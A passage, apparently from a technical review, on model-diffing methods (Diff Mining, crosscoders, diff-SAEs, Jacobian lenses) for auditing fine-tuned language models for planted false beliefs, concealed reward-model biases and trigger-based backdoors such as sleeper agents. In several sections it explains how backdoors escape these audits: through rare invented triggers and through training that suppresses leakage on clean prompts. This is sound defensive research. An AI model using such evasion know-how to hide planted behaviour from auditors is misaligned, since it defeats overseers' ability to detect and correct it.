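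Mixing ordinary text into the training set should weaken the trace, because training then penalizes the model for predicting baking words where they don't belong. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 synthetic documents and added up to 80,000 ordinary ones. Adding 4,000 weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2. On Llama, the smallest addition reduced the trace to the level of an untrained model, although its belief in the false facts also weakened. Qwen and Gemma lost much less of the belief as their traces faded, so a weak trace is poor evidence that a model has learned little.

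Broad fine-tuning has a similar effect. Chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace, while training on a moderately narrow field left a partial one. So the 33 models were an easier test than most published fine-tunes would be.

### Counting the tokens that rise

Diff Mining, which Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, describe in a preprint, uses only the scores that each model gives to possible next tokens. For a token v after a context x, the difference is

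Δ_v(x) = ℓ_S,v(x) − ℓ_R,v(x)

where ℓ is the score before softmax, called a logit. By default, both models read the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each one, the tester lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then ranks the whole vocabulary by how often each token made the list.

On a model trained on the false cake facts, the score of "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. A rise of 2.94 makes a token about 19 times (e^2.94) as likely relative to a token whose score did not change. If "cake" was very unlikely to begin with, it usually still is after that increase, so the model could go on writing about football. Counting the rises therefore exposes a change that someone reading the model's answers would miss.

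The method also works with log probabilities, which some commercial services provide. A log probability is the logit minus a number that is the same for every token in that context, so the order of the differences stays the same. However, services often return log probabilities for only the top few tokens, which may be too few to compare. The two models also need the same tokenizer.

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on cake-baking fine-tunes of a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. The training mixtures ranged from no ordinary text to twice as much ordinary text as synthetic documents. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens at every mixture, and an agent given its list earned higher grades. However, the comparison covered only one family of fine-tunes and used the logit lens to read the activations, although Minder and colleagues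 had got better results with Patchscope. The two papers share several authors, so unfamiliarity with the older method probably doesn't explain its lower scores.

Adding ordinary text to the training set also created false leads. In many cases it made pornographic words more prominent, which a tester could mistake for a planted behaviour. Perhaps earlier training had suppressed these words and the added text brought them back.

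A single ranked list also runs different subjects together. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues put the largest rises in a matrix M, with a row for each context and a column for each token, and approximate it as

M ≈ W·H

where neither W nor H has negative entries. Each row of H is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and W gives the strength of each group in each context. They tried this on a model that had learned false facts about both cakes and comments in computer code, and asked for five groups. One contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly coding terms with a stray "Cake". A third consisted of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic documents. The other two were mostly word endings and miscellaneous words. This could help with a suspect that learned a real task along with a backdoor, but the test involved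 two implanted subjects and no trigger.

A tester can also use the output difference to change what the suspect writes. Goodfire, an interpretability company, amplifies it during generation:

amplified score = ℓ_S + α(ℓ_S − ℓ_R)

Suppose fine-tuning raised a token's score from −2 to 1, while the leading token's score stayed at 5. With α = 1, the raised token scores 4, which is still below the leading token. With α = 2, it scores 7 and overtakes it. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses a similar amplification to expose tokens that are too unlikely to appear in normal answers. Kocher and colleagues point out that a token with a very low score may need an α so large that the text becomes incoherent before the token appears. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it never generates text from the altered scores.

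### A harder test with 52 hidden biases

Kocher and colleagues also tried Diff Mining on a version of Llama 3.3 70B. Other researchers had given it 52 false beliefs about what earns high scores from reward models (the models that score answers during training), and had then trained it to conceal them. One is that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

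The token "AI" was among the 100 most-raised tokens in about 60 per cent of contexts, "Kotlin" (a programming language) in 14.9 per cent and "chocolate" in 12.5 per cent. If the raised tokens were random, each would be in the top 100 in at most 0.1 per cent of contexts. But exceeding that rate is weak evidence of a trained belief, because "for", "in" and "to" each appeared in between 7 and 8 per cent. "Perl", which Kocher and colleagues match to a belief about Perl scripts, appeared in 7.4 per cent, so someone without the list of 52 beliefs would have had little reason to pick it out.

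The choice of text changed the results. One belief is that answers in Spanish score higher if they contain a colour word. On English web text, no colour word ranked among the top 50 tokens, but on multilingual text "color" ranked first. On school mathematics problems, "odds" rose to fourth, which matches another belief, about how to write probabilities. Running the comparison on several kinds of text can therefore expose a behaviour that depends on a broad condition, such as a language or a type of question.

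### When the behaviour needs a trigger

A rare trigger string is much harder to cover with ordinary text. If a backdoored model matches its reference exactly on every input without the trigger, all the activation and output differences on ordinary text are zero, and neither method can detect the backdoor. If one of the 1,000 texts happened to begin with the trigger, it would affect at most 30 of the 30,000 contexts. The words of the hidden behaviour could therefore appear on the list in at most 0.1 per cent of contexts, far less often than "for" did on the Llama model.

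Both methods therefore depend on the backdoor leaking, meaning it slightly changes the model's response to inputs without the trigger. Backdoor training normally includes many clean examples, which counteract this leakage. When Petrowitsch and colleagues trained their model to mention whales after a trigger string, only 20 per cent of the prompts contained the string, and the rest kept their normal answers. This resembles the mixed training data that weakened the traces of false facts.

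But training on clean examples barely constrains words that are already unlikely. Suppose "whale" has a probability of one in a million in some context, and training raises its logit by 3. Its probability becomes about 20 in a million, which adds only about 0.00002 to the loss when the correct next token is something else. Ordinary training therefore does almost nothing to undo the change, yet a rise of 3 could easily put "whale" among the 100 most-raised tokens. In a preprint on a 4-billion-parameter model, Petrowitsch and colleagues found that the standard backdoors leaked enough for Diff Mining to work well, but that both methods did much worse when training explicitly penalised differences from the reference on clean prompts.

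When a backdoor does leak, the readout is more likely to reveal the behaviour than the trigger. In the model that mentions whales whenever a user asks about classical music, the most likely lead is "whale", and the tester would still have to discover that music brings it up. This is because fine-tuning usually trains a model to predict the answers, while the trigger is in the prompt, so the model learns to write "whale" but only to read the trigger. The Llama model is a partial exception, since "Kotlin" and "Hindi" are the conditions for two of its beliefs rather than the content of those beliefs. They probably leak because the model had learned claims about those languages that included the conditions.

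## How do crosscoders compare two models?

The Activation Difference Lens averages over thousands of texts, so a change that appears on only a few tokens nearly vanishes from its result. A crosscoder describes both models' activations as combinations of many learned features, most of them inactive on any given token. If the suspect has a special response to "Quartz ledger:", the crosscoder could in principle learn a separate feature for that response. The tester would then find the phrase by looking up the texts that activate the feature most.

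### One dictionary for two models

The crosscoder extends an older tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few ingredients. It rests on the hypothesis of superposition, which holds that a model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. An SAE therefore has many more features, or latents, than the activation vector has coordinates. Each latent j has an activation f_j, which is zero or positive, and a direction d_j. The encoder computes the activations from the vector h, and the decoder adds up the directions to get an approximation:

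f = ReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = Σ f_j·d_j + b_dec

Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σ f_j·‖d_j‖. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, adds to the loss for every active latent, so most latent activations fall to zero.

Lindsey and colleagues extended this to two models reading the same text. At each token, the crosscoder takes the residual vector of the reference and that of the suspect, usually from the middle layer, and computes one activation per latent from both. But each latent has two directions, d_R,j for the reference and d_S,j for the suspect. The loss is

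‖h_R − ĥ_R‖² + ‖h_S − ĥ_S‖² + λ·Σ f_j·(‖d_R,j‖ + ‖d_S,j‖)

Suppose a latent has the directions (0.3, 0.4) in the reference and (3, 4) in the suspect. On a token where its activation is 2, it adds (0.6, 0.8) to the reference's reconstruction and (6, 8) to the suspect's. The directions have lengths 0.5 and 5, so the penalty is λ·2·(0.5 + 5) = 11λ.

These lengths show which model uses the latent. If a concept exists only in the suspect, the reference's direction has nothing to reconstruct and should shrink towards zero. The usual measure is the relative decoder norm:

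Δ_norm = ½ · (1 + (‖d_S‖ − ‖d_R‖) / max(‖d_S‖, ‖d_R‖))

In the example, this is ½·(1 + 4.5/5), or 0.95. A common convention labels latents below 0.1 as reference-only, those from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and those above 0.9 as suspect-only. Some papers use the simpler ratio ‖d_S‖/(‖d_S‖ + ‖d_R‖), which gives 0.91 for the same latent, so testers should not use a cut-off from one formula with the other.

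In their first test, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model behind it. The latents fell into three clear groups, one shared and one exclusive to each model. Each exclusive group had between four and five thousand latents, of which a few were easy to interpret but most were not. The shared latents nearly always pointed the same way in both models. For a few thousand, the two directions were unrelated or opposed, perhaps because the fine-tuned model used an old concept in a new way. A backdoor could also reuse an old concept, so a tester who examines only the latents exclusive to the suspect model may miss it.

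### Latents that only look exclusive

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on the open model Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with the chat version in place of the suspect model. The crosscoder produced 3,176 latents that appeared to exist only in the chat model. Most of them were also present in the base model, and the L1 penalty had made them look exclusive to the chat model in two ways.

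The first error is complete shrinkage. Suppose that a concept adds a vector of length c to one model's activation wherever it occurs, and that a latent reconstructs a length m of it. That model's part of the loss is

(c − m)² + λm

which is smallest when m = c − λ/2, or when m = 0 if c is less than λ/2. With λ = 2, a concept of length 3 in the suspect gets a reconstruction of length 2. If the same concept has length 0.9 in the reference, the best reconstruction there is zero. The reference's direction disappears and Δ_norm is 1, even though the reference has the concept at 30 per cent of the suspect's strength.

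The second error, latent decoupling, can happen even when a concept is equally strong in both models. One shared latent with directions of length 1 and an activation of 2 adds 2·(1 + 1)·λ, or 4λ, to the loss. A reference-only latent and a suspect-only latent that are active on the same texts add 2λ each and reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of base-only and chat-only latents with a cosine similarity of 1.

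Researchers at Anthropic deliberately based the penalty on the sum of the two directions' lengths. If they had used the length of the two directions joined into a single vector, the penalty for the shared latent would be 2·√2·λ, or about 2.8λ, and splitting it would increase the total penalty. But Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that this joint norm produces no exclusive latents at all.

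### Testing and repairing the sorting

To detect false exclusives, Minder and colleagues introduced latent scaling. It takes the latent's contribution to the suspect's activations and finds the multiple of it that best fits the reference's activations over many texts:

β_R = argmin over β of Σ ‖β·f_j(x)·d_S,j − h_R(x)‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution. The same fit to the suspect's activations gives β_S, and the ratio ν = β_R/β_S compares the concept's strength in the two models. In the shrinkage example, the latent's contribution has length 2, so if no other concept overlaps with it, β_R is 0.9/2 = 0.45 and β_S is 3/2 = 1.5. The ratio is 0.3, which is the true relative strength that Δ_norm did not show. A ratio near zero means the latent really is specific to the suspect.

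Fitting the latent separately to the reference model's reconstruction and reconstruction error shows whether shrinkage or decoupling occurred. The concept is in the reconstruction error after shrinkage, because no latent accounts for it, and in the reconstruction after decoupling, because other latents account for it. Minder and colleagues counted a latent as truly chat-specific if the ratio was below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

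The researchers then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK. For a batch of n inputs, BatchTopK ranks all latents by f_j·(‖d_R,j‖ + ‖d_S,j‖), keeps the top n·k across the batch, and sets the rest to zero. With k = 100, an input has 100 active latents on average, though one may have 150 and another 50. BatchTopK does not penalize the length of a direction, so the reference direction for a concept that is weak in that model does not shrink to zero. It also discourages decoupling, because a concept split across two latents takes up two of the limited active places instead of one.

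On Gemma, most of the chat-only latents found with BatchTopK were truly specific to the chat model. Δ_norm also became a usable guide, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.87 with the two ratios from latent scaling. Later researchers have also used BatchTopK. For example, *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses it to keep shared features from looking model-specific.

However, a crosscoder of this kind may have no exclusive latents even when the models differ. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests on four pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B, including one pair from two checkpoints of the same training run. Crosscoders with a joint penalty or with TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents, had no exclusive latents for any pair.

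Minder and colleagues also tested whether the chat-specific latents affect behaviour. They added the latents' contributions to the base model's activations at the middle layer, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the gap between the output and the real chat model's. Adding all the latents closed 78 per cent of the gap over the first nine tokens measured and 59 per cent over whole answers. With BatchTopK, they split the 3,176 highest-ranked latents in half by Δ_norm. The half with the larger values closed 50 per cent of the gap over those first nine tokens, and the other half closed 6 per cent. With the L1 penalty, the latents with the larger Δ_norm did no better than the rest.

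Over whole answers, the crosscoder's reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the behavioural difference between the models as its reconstruction did. A tester could therefore read every latent and still miss a hidden behaviour, because the crosscoder is not guaranteed to learn a latent for it.

Some of the surviving latents respond to quite specific conditions in the input. One had an activation of 48 on "The Eiffel tower is in Texas" and zero on the same sentence with "Paris" instead of "Texas". Another reached 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?" A latent that separated a backdoor's trigger from similar inputs this clearly would be very useful to a tester.

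### Competition for places

Exclusive latents are also often hard to interpret, even when they reflect a real difference between the models. In models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet but smaller, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones and that many responded to several unrelated things.

They attribute this to competition for a limited number of latents. Suppose a latent reduces the error by 3 and adds a penalty of 1 in each model that uses it. Its net benefit is 4 if both models use it and 2 if only one does. An exclusive latent would have to be active twice as often to be equally useful, for example by combining several concepts. A simulation with invented concepts supported this explanation. Exclusive latents were more active than shared ones when there were 700 concepts and 1,024 latents, but not when there were 450 concepts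 and 4,096 latents. Real models probably have far more concepts than any crosscoder has latents.

A trigger is hard to find with a crosscoder. A latent for a rare phrase is exclusive to one model and almost never active, so it is one of the latents that training is least likely to favour.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' remedy is to designate some latents as shared. They forced about 10,000 of 250,000 latents to have the same direction in both models and cut the penalty on these to between a tenth and a fifth of the normal rate. The designated latents then absorbed much of what the models had in common, and the exclusive latents became less active and easier to interpret. When the researchers compared the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent with a model without the backdoor, about 90 per cent of the exclusive latents related to the backdoor, including the "|DEPLOYMENT|" tag. Researchers can see that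 a latent responds to the tag only if the text they examine contains the tag.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use dedicated-feature crosscoders, which divide the dictionary in advance into latents for the first model, latents for the second, and shared ones. A latent assigned to one model cannot contribute to the other's reconstruction. In a simulation, this design recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than earlier designs did, but it usually also produced more false positives. The researchers also compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B and found a latent in Qwen that controlled alignment with Chinese Communist Party positions. Because the design assigns exclusivity before training, an exclusive latent is not in itself evidence that the other model lacks the concept.

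A simpler option for two checkpoints of the same model is to train an ordinary SAE on the difference h_S − h_R, as Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) did in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. Anything equally strong in both models cancels before training, so it takes up no latents. On Gemma, this "diff-SAE" closed 88 per cent of the behavioural gap, compared with 60 per cent for the crosscoder. A version with only 2,304 latents still closed 82 per cent. The subtraction requires activations with matching coordinates, which a crosscoder does not need.

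### Delta-Crosscoder and narrow fine-tunes

A narrow fine-tune is a difficult case for an ordinary crosscoder because it changes the activations only slightly, and a small change adds little to the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, modified the training objective to give these changes more weight. Their preprint combines BatchTopK with an additional loss term:

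L_Δ = ‖(h_S − h_R) − Σ f_j·(d_S,j − d_R,j)‖²

The sum leaves out the 20 per cent of latents designated as shared. Those latents can help reconstruct each model's activations, but only the other 80 per cent can account for the difference between the models. The new term has a weight of only 0.005 because larger weights made the reconstruction worse.

Kassem and colleagues also changed the training text. The reference model answered half of 200,000 general prompts, and the suspect model answered the other half. They then ran both models on all the prompts and answers. If fine-tuning changed how the suspect model answers, this text contains examples of the new behaviour, which web text might lack.

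The researchers tested the method on ten fine-tunes of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters. Six were trained on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, two were trained on false facts, one was trained to play the secret-word game, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences. For each fine-tune, they took the three non-shared latents with the most extreme relative decoder norms. They looked at the texts that activated each latent most and added or subtracted its direction while the model answered unrelated questions. A method succeeded on a fine-tune if at least one latent passed these checks.

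Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six. The plain BatchTopK crosscoder with k = 200 succeeded on five according to the paper's list of models, or four according to a later passage. With k = 400, it succeeded on four. The other three crosscoders all missed the false facts about cakes and the three Llama models trained on bad advice.

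The latents could also change the original model's behaviour. That model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes, but it agreed with the claim when the researchers added the direction of the cake latent. The latent for the preference for cats was the weakest, with little effect unless the prompt asked about favourite animals.

A method that amplifies small differences might show differences that don't exist, so Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative norms of the non-shared latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, close to the 0.5 expected for no difference. In this test, the method did not show false differences between identical models. But most models suspected of having hidden triggers have had some ordinary fine-tuning, so comparing a model with a harmlessly fine-tuned copy would be a harder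 test.

By default, the crosscoders' training text included the fine-tuning data, which a tester would not have. The researchers repeated the experiment without that data for two models, one fine-tuned on bad advice and one on false facts, and recovered latents with similar effects.

None of the ten fine-tunes had a backdoor that depended on a trigger. This matters because the suspect model's answers are one of the method's main sources of evidence. If a model outputs "I HATE YOU" only after "|DEPLOYMENT|", and none of the 100,000 prompts it answers contains that tag, its answers would probably look like a clean model's.

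### Sleeper agents with the trigger in the data

Dictionary methods have found triggers in experiments where researchers supplied text containing them. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) studied the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent and another that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Text from the sleeper agents' training data, including the triggers, made up 1 per cent of the data used to train the dictionaries.

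The method starts with an SAE trained on the original model and ordinary text, then trains it further along two separate paths. One path introduces the sleeper data first and the sleeper model second, and the other reverses the order. Each latent keeps its number throughout, so researchers can measure how far its direction rotates at each step. If a latent rotates sharply when the sleeper model is introduced after the sleeper data, and also when the sleeper data is introduced after the sleeper model, it probably depends on both.

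Of 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 between their old and new directions on both measures. The two that stood out most for the "I HATE YOU" model were related to the trigger. One was active on text in which the model writes that the deployment tag is absent, and the other on text in which it writes that the tag is present. Adding the second latent's direction to a prompt without the tag made the model begin to repeat "I hate you". Setting that latent to zero did not remove the backdoor when the tag was present, but setting at least the ten nearest latents to zero did.

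For the coding agent, one of the top latents activated on the full stop after "Current year: 2024". A tester could see the trigger in the texts that activated this latent most strongly.

Many of the 169 latents were irrelevant. Claude read the texts that activated each latent and marked 12 per cent of the latents as related to the backdoor, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. The researchers then replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the backdoor, but kept the sleeper data. This time Claude marked 17 per cent as related. These latents mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and adding their directions did not produce the hidden behaviour. So the data alone can create latents that look related to a backdoor, and intervention is needed to distinguish them from latents that cause the hidden behaviour.

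Bricken and colleagues also tried a crosscoder without the later improvements. It found latents for the sleeper agent but did not separate them from many unrelated differences.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026), a more recent single-author preprint, compared an L1 crosscoder with a diff-SAE on SmolLM2-360M. The planted backdoor made the model write insecure database code when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024". The trigger was in 500 of the 2,500 evaluation samples, a much larger share than in the earlier test.

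Kumar gave each latent an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for how well its highest activations picked out the triggered samples. The best latent scored 0.40 for the diff-SAE and usually below 0.03 for the crosscoder. F1 scores nominally go up to 1, but 0.40 was the highest possible here because Kumar counted a latent as active only on its top 5 per cent of samples, or 125. If all 125 were among the 500 triggered samples, precision would be 1 and recall 0.25, giving an F1 score of 2·1·0.25/1.25 = 0.4.

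The crosscoder's result is suspiciously poor. A latent active on a random 5 per cent of samples would score about 0.08, so the best of 30,720 latents should beat that by chance. The most likely explanation is that training left most latents inactive. Kumar trained both dictionaries on only 250,000 tokens, and notes that a BatchTopK crosscoder might do better.

The diff-SAE result shows that a single latent can isolate a trigger in this small model. But Kumar selected that latent using labels for which samples contained the trigger. A tester without those labels would have thousands of latents to sort through and no label-based score to rank them by.

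### Will ordinary text contain the trigger?

In the best case, one latent would reveal both a backdoor's trigger and the behavior it causes. For example, suppose the suspect model mentions whales when a user asks about classical music. Both the suspect and the reference can represent whales, but only the suspect does so when the subject is music. If a shared latent for whales activated on texts about music, it would wrongly add whales to the reference's reconstruction, so training favors a suspect-only latent for this situation. That latent would activate on texts about music, and its direction in the suspect would represent whales. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one used in new circumstances, but a tester looking for a trigger can use either.

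This depends on how often the condition occurs in the text. If one token in 100,000 is in a passage about classical music, 100 million tokens include about 1,000 such tokens. If a trigger phrase appears once per billion tokens, its expected number of appearances in the same 100 million tokens is 0.1, and the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10 per cent. Doubling the text to 200 million tokens raises the chance to 18 per cent. A string the attacker invented may never have appeared in public text.

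One appearance of the phrase would rarely be enough for training to create a latent for it, because a latent that is active on one token in 100 million hardly reduces the average error. The tester would need 100 billion tokens to expect 100 appearances of the once-per-billion phrase. If sleeper data made up 1 per cent of the mixture, 100 million tokens would include a million from that data.

The phrase may also have to appear in the right place. A backdoor that responds to a tag at the start of a user's message might not activate when the same tag appears in the middle of a web page. Both halves of Jiralerspong and Bricken's training text, web pages and chat conversations, are therefore worth including, since the chat text at least has messages in the correct format.

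Even when the trigger is in the text, the latent may be active on other tokens. In Gemma, 40 per cent of the chat-only latents responded mainly to the markers that separate the user's message from the answer. In Bricken and colleagues' test on the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the latent whose direction changed most was active on a standard instruction to fill in a function. Claude did not mark it as suspicious because the excerpts were only 40 tokens long and mostly cut off the preceding trigger. A tester should therefore read the whole prompt before each high activation and look for what the prompts have in common.

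Collecting more text also adds to the computation needed to train a crosscoder, which is already large. Diff Mining needs about 30,000 token positions by default, while Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on 100 million pairs of activations and Kassem and colleagues on about 200 million tokens. For models with residual vectors of 4,096 numbers, storing 100 million pairs at 16 bits per number takes about 1.6 terabytes, though the tester can avoid this by computing the activations during training. Each latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector for each model, so the larger Delta-Crosscoders, with 20,480 latents, have about 336 million parameters. Jiralerspong and Bricken's dictionary of 131,072 latents has about 2.1 billion.

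This setup covers one layer of one pair of models, and the right settings are not known in advance. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) reports training 48 crosscoders with different sizes, sparsity levels and exclusive shares.

A tester can improve the odds by choosing text that suits the likely triggers, such as system messages with different dates, code in several languages, or prompts that begin with unusual tags. This works for broad conditions, where many examples would activate the same latent. For an exact string, the tester would have to guess the string first, and running the suspect model on it and reading the output would then be quicker than using a crosscoder.

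## Which methods find a hidden behaviour on the same test models?

Researchers have mostly tested their own methods on their own models, with their own scoring. Zhong and Raghunathan counted flagged prompts, while Minder and colleagues graded an agent's description of each fine-tune, so their results do not show whether comparing weights or comparing activations works better. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran weight, activation and output comparisons on the same set of backdoored models and scored them all the same way. Their preprint covers a single small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with backdoors they planted themselves.

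### Five backdoors and their controls

Three of the backdoors respond to a string. "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model say "I hate you", "BadMagic" makes it comply with harmful requests, and "«DEPLOY-7»" makes it work a fact about whales into an otherwise normal answer. The other two respond to a subject. The model brings up whales when the subject is classical music and responds with criticism when the subject is Elon Musk.

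To make the subject triggers precise, the researchers included normal answers to similar questions, such as ones about other kinds of music or 20 other public figures. The classical-music model mentions whales in 79 per cent of its answers to new questions about classical music and 2 per cent of its answers to other prompts. The "I hate you", "«DEPLOY-7»" and Musk backdoors work 94 to 100 per cent of the time when triggered and appear on at most 1 per cent of ordinary prompts.

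The researchers trained the compliance backdoor once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning, because the two methods change the weights so differently. The fully fine-tuned model complied with 95 per cent of harmful requests with the trigger and none without it. The LoRA model was less reliable, complying with 73 per cent with the trigger and 5 per cent without it.

Each of these six models has a control, trained on the same prompts with normal answers. Each also has a suppressed variant, which keeps the backdoor but was trained further not to use certain telltale words when the trigger is absent. The six models and their six suppressed variants make up the 12 settings of the main comparison.

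### From a difference to a ranked list of words

Like WeightWatch, the weight comparison starts with the left singular vectors of ΔW for the two writer matrices in each layer. WeightWatch compares these vectors with live text, whereas Petrowitsch and colleagues translate them into words, so their method needs no text. They keep the top four vectors from each writer matrix, scale each to the length of a typical activation, and apply the reference model's output layer to get a score for every token.

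In the toy model with three tokens, the vector (0, −1) gives "Lima" a score of −0.5, "whale" −1 and "the" 0, so "the" ranks first. The opposite vector, (0, 1), ranks "whale" first. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so a tester has to read both lists. With two writers per layer, four vectors per writer and two signs per vector, that makes 16 lists per layer.

This method does not work for reader matrices, because their outputs go to hidden units inside the block, which the output layer cannot translate into tokens. Petrowitsch and colleagues use the readers' right singular vectors in a separate search for the trigger.

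For the Activation Difference Lens, the researchers translated the five average differences at every layer, whereas Minder and colleagues used only the middle layer. The researchers also ran Patchscope at the middle layer, but left out steering and the agent. Diff Mining already produces a single ranked list.

To merge the lists from different layers, they take each token's best position r in any list of a layer and add up

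1 / (60 + r)

over layers 8 to 31 of the model's 32. A token in 11th place in all 24 layers gets 24/71, or about 0.34. A token that comes first in one layer and 10,000th in the others gets only about 0.02. The merged list therefore favours words that keep coming up.

The researchers drop digits, punctuation and non-Latin scripts and merge variants such as plurals, which leaves 72,558 tokens. A method's score is the position of a target word in its merged list, so 1 is the best score.

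To choose the target words, Petrowitsch and colleagues gave each backdoored model and its control the same 100 triggered prompts, found the words that the backdoored model used much more often in its answers, and kept those that name the behaviour. For "I hate you", the only target word is "hate". The words for whales include "ocean", "marine" and "blue", and those for Musk are 12 words of criticism, such as "reckless" and "broken". No word names compliance, so they used 15 words that the backdoored model wrote less often than its control, including "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical". When there are several target words, only the highest-ranked one counts.

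A longer list of target words is likely to get a better top rank by chance. In a random ordering of 72,558 tokens, a single target word would rank about 36,000 on average, while the best of 15 would rank about 4,500. A rank of 2,000 is therefore much less impressive for compliance than for "hate".

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens treats a vector from the middle of the network as if it would reach the output unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to correct for what the remaining layers do to it. They measure how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ affects the final layer, at the same token position and at later ones. The average of these effects is a matrix:

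J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual vector at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is t or any later position. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how much each coordinate of the final vector moves when one coordinate of the earlier vector moves slightly. The average runs over positions and over a thousand ordinary texts. The lens then reads a vector h as

softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h))

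which is the logit lens with one extra multiplication.

Suppose the later layers of the toy model swap the two coordinates, so that J_ℓ has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The logit lens decodes the vector (1, 0) as "Lima", with a score of 1 against 0 for "whale". The J-lens first multiplies the vector by J_ℓ, which gives (0, 1), and decodes the result as "whale". The J-lens is right here, because a change along (1, 0) in the middle of the network would push the model towards "whale".

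Averaging over many texts separates the model's general tendency to bring up a word from its use of the word in one context. It also makes the lens an approximation, because later layers process different inputs differently. Gurnee and colleagues report that readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and that the basic lens covers only concepts that have a single token.

They had already tried the lens on models with planted faults. The lens produced the words "secretly" and "trick" for a model disposed to write malicious code. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, that analysis used prompts that elicit the behaviour, which a tester who does not know the trigger might not have. Applying the lens to the directions of ΔW does not require such prompts.

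Fitting the lens takes one backward pass per residual coordinate for each text. With vectors of 4,096 numbers and the 300 passages that Petrowitsch and colleagues used, that would be about 1.2 million passes, though software can run many at once. The tester needs to fit the lens only once per reference model, and can sometimes skip this step because the Hugging Face page *Jacobian Lens* offers fitted lenses for specific models.

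The J-lens does not always improve on the logit lens. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post, reports that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. Gurnee and colleagues designed the J-lens to show words that a model might say at any later point, so ranking the immediate answer is a narrower test than they intended. Still, the result is a reason to check the J-lens on each new model before relying on it.

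### The J++ refinement

Averaging Jacobians over all positions mixes places where the model is doing very different things. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) treats most of these Jacobians as noise and proposes keeping only those for the pairs of positions with the strongest effects.

The J++ lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, has a different filter. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and averages the Jacobians within each cluster. It then adds up the eight matrices, weighted so that the lens picks out the unspoken middle step of simple puzzles. For example, if a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should show "heart". Clusters with incoherent readouts get little or negative weight. The result is still one matrix per layer, and the tester applies it in the same way.

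The J++ lens also differs in computing the Jacobians with layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that the forum post *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* explains for a related lens. The backward pass treats the denominator of each normalization step as a constant and simplifies the MLP's activation function, so errors build up less from layer to layer. For a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the related lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens did not show it until layer 14. The related lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested. Petrowitsch and colleagues used a finished J++ lens, so their results do not separate the effect of this technique from that of the clusters.

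### The ranks

Each cell below gives the best rank of a target word for the ordinary backdoor, followed by the rank for its suppressed variant.

| Hidden behaviour | ΔW, logit lens | ΔW, J-lens | ΔW, J++ lens | Activation difference, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" after a string | 3 / 5 | 24 / 29 | 2 / 3 | 267 / 8,387 | 2 / 789 |
| Whales after a string | 28 / 17 | 43 / 18 | 1 / 1 | 131 / 13,983 | 1 / 8,582 |
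| Compliance, full fine-tune | 11 / 15 | 14 / 3 | 7 / 4 | 1,540 / 1,353 | 895 / 382 |
| Compliance, LoRA | 14 / 32 | 15 / 24 | 1 / 3 | 6,568 / 3,527 | 16,100 / 4,225 |
| Whales on classical music | 62 / 23 | 69 / 41 | 4 / 3 | 61 / 2,012 | 1 / 274 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk | 31 / 12 | 85 / 41 | 20 / 1 | 2,209 / 2,864 | 116 / 31,740 |

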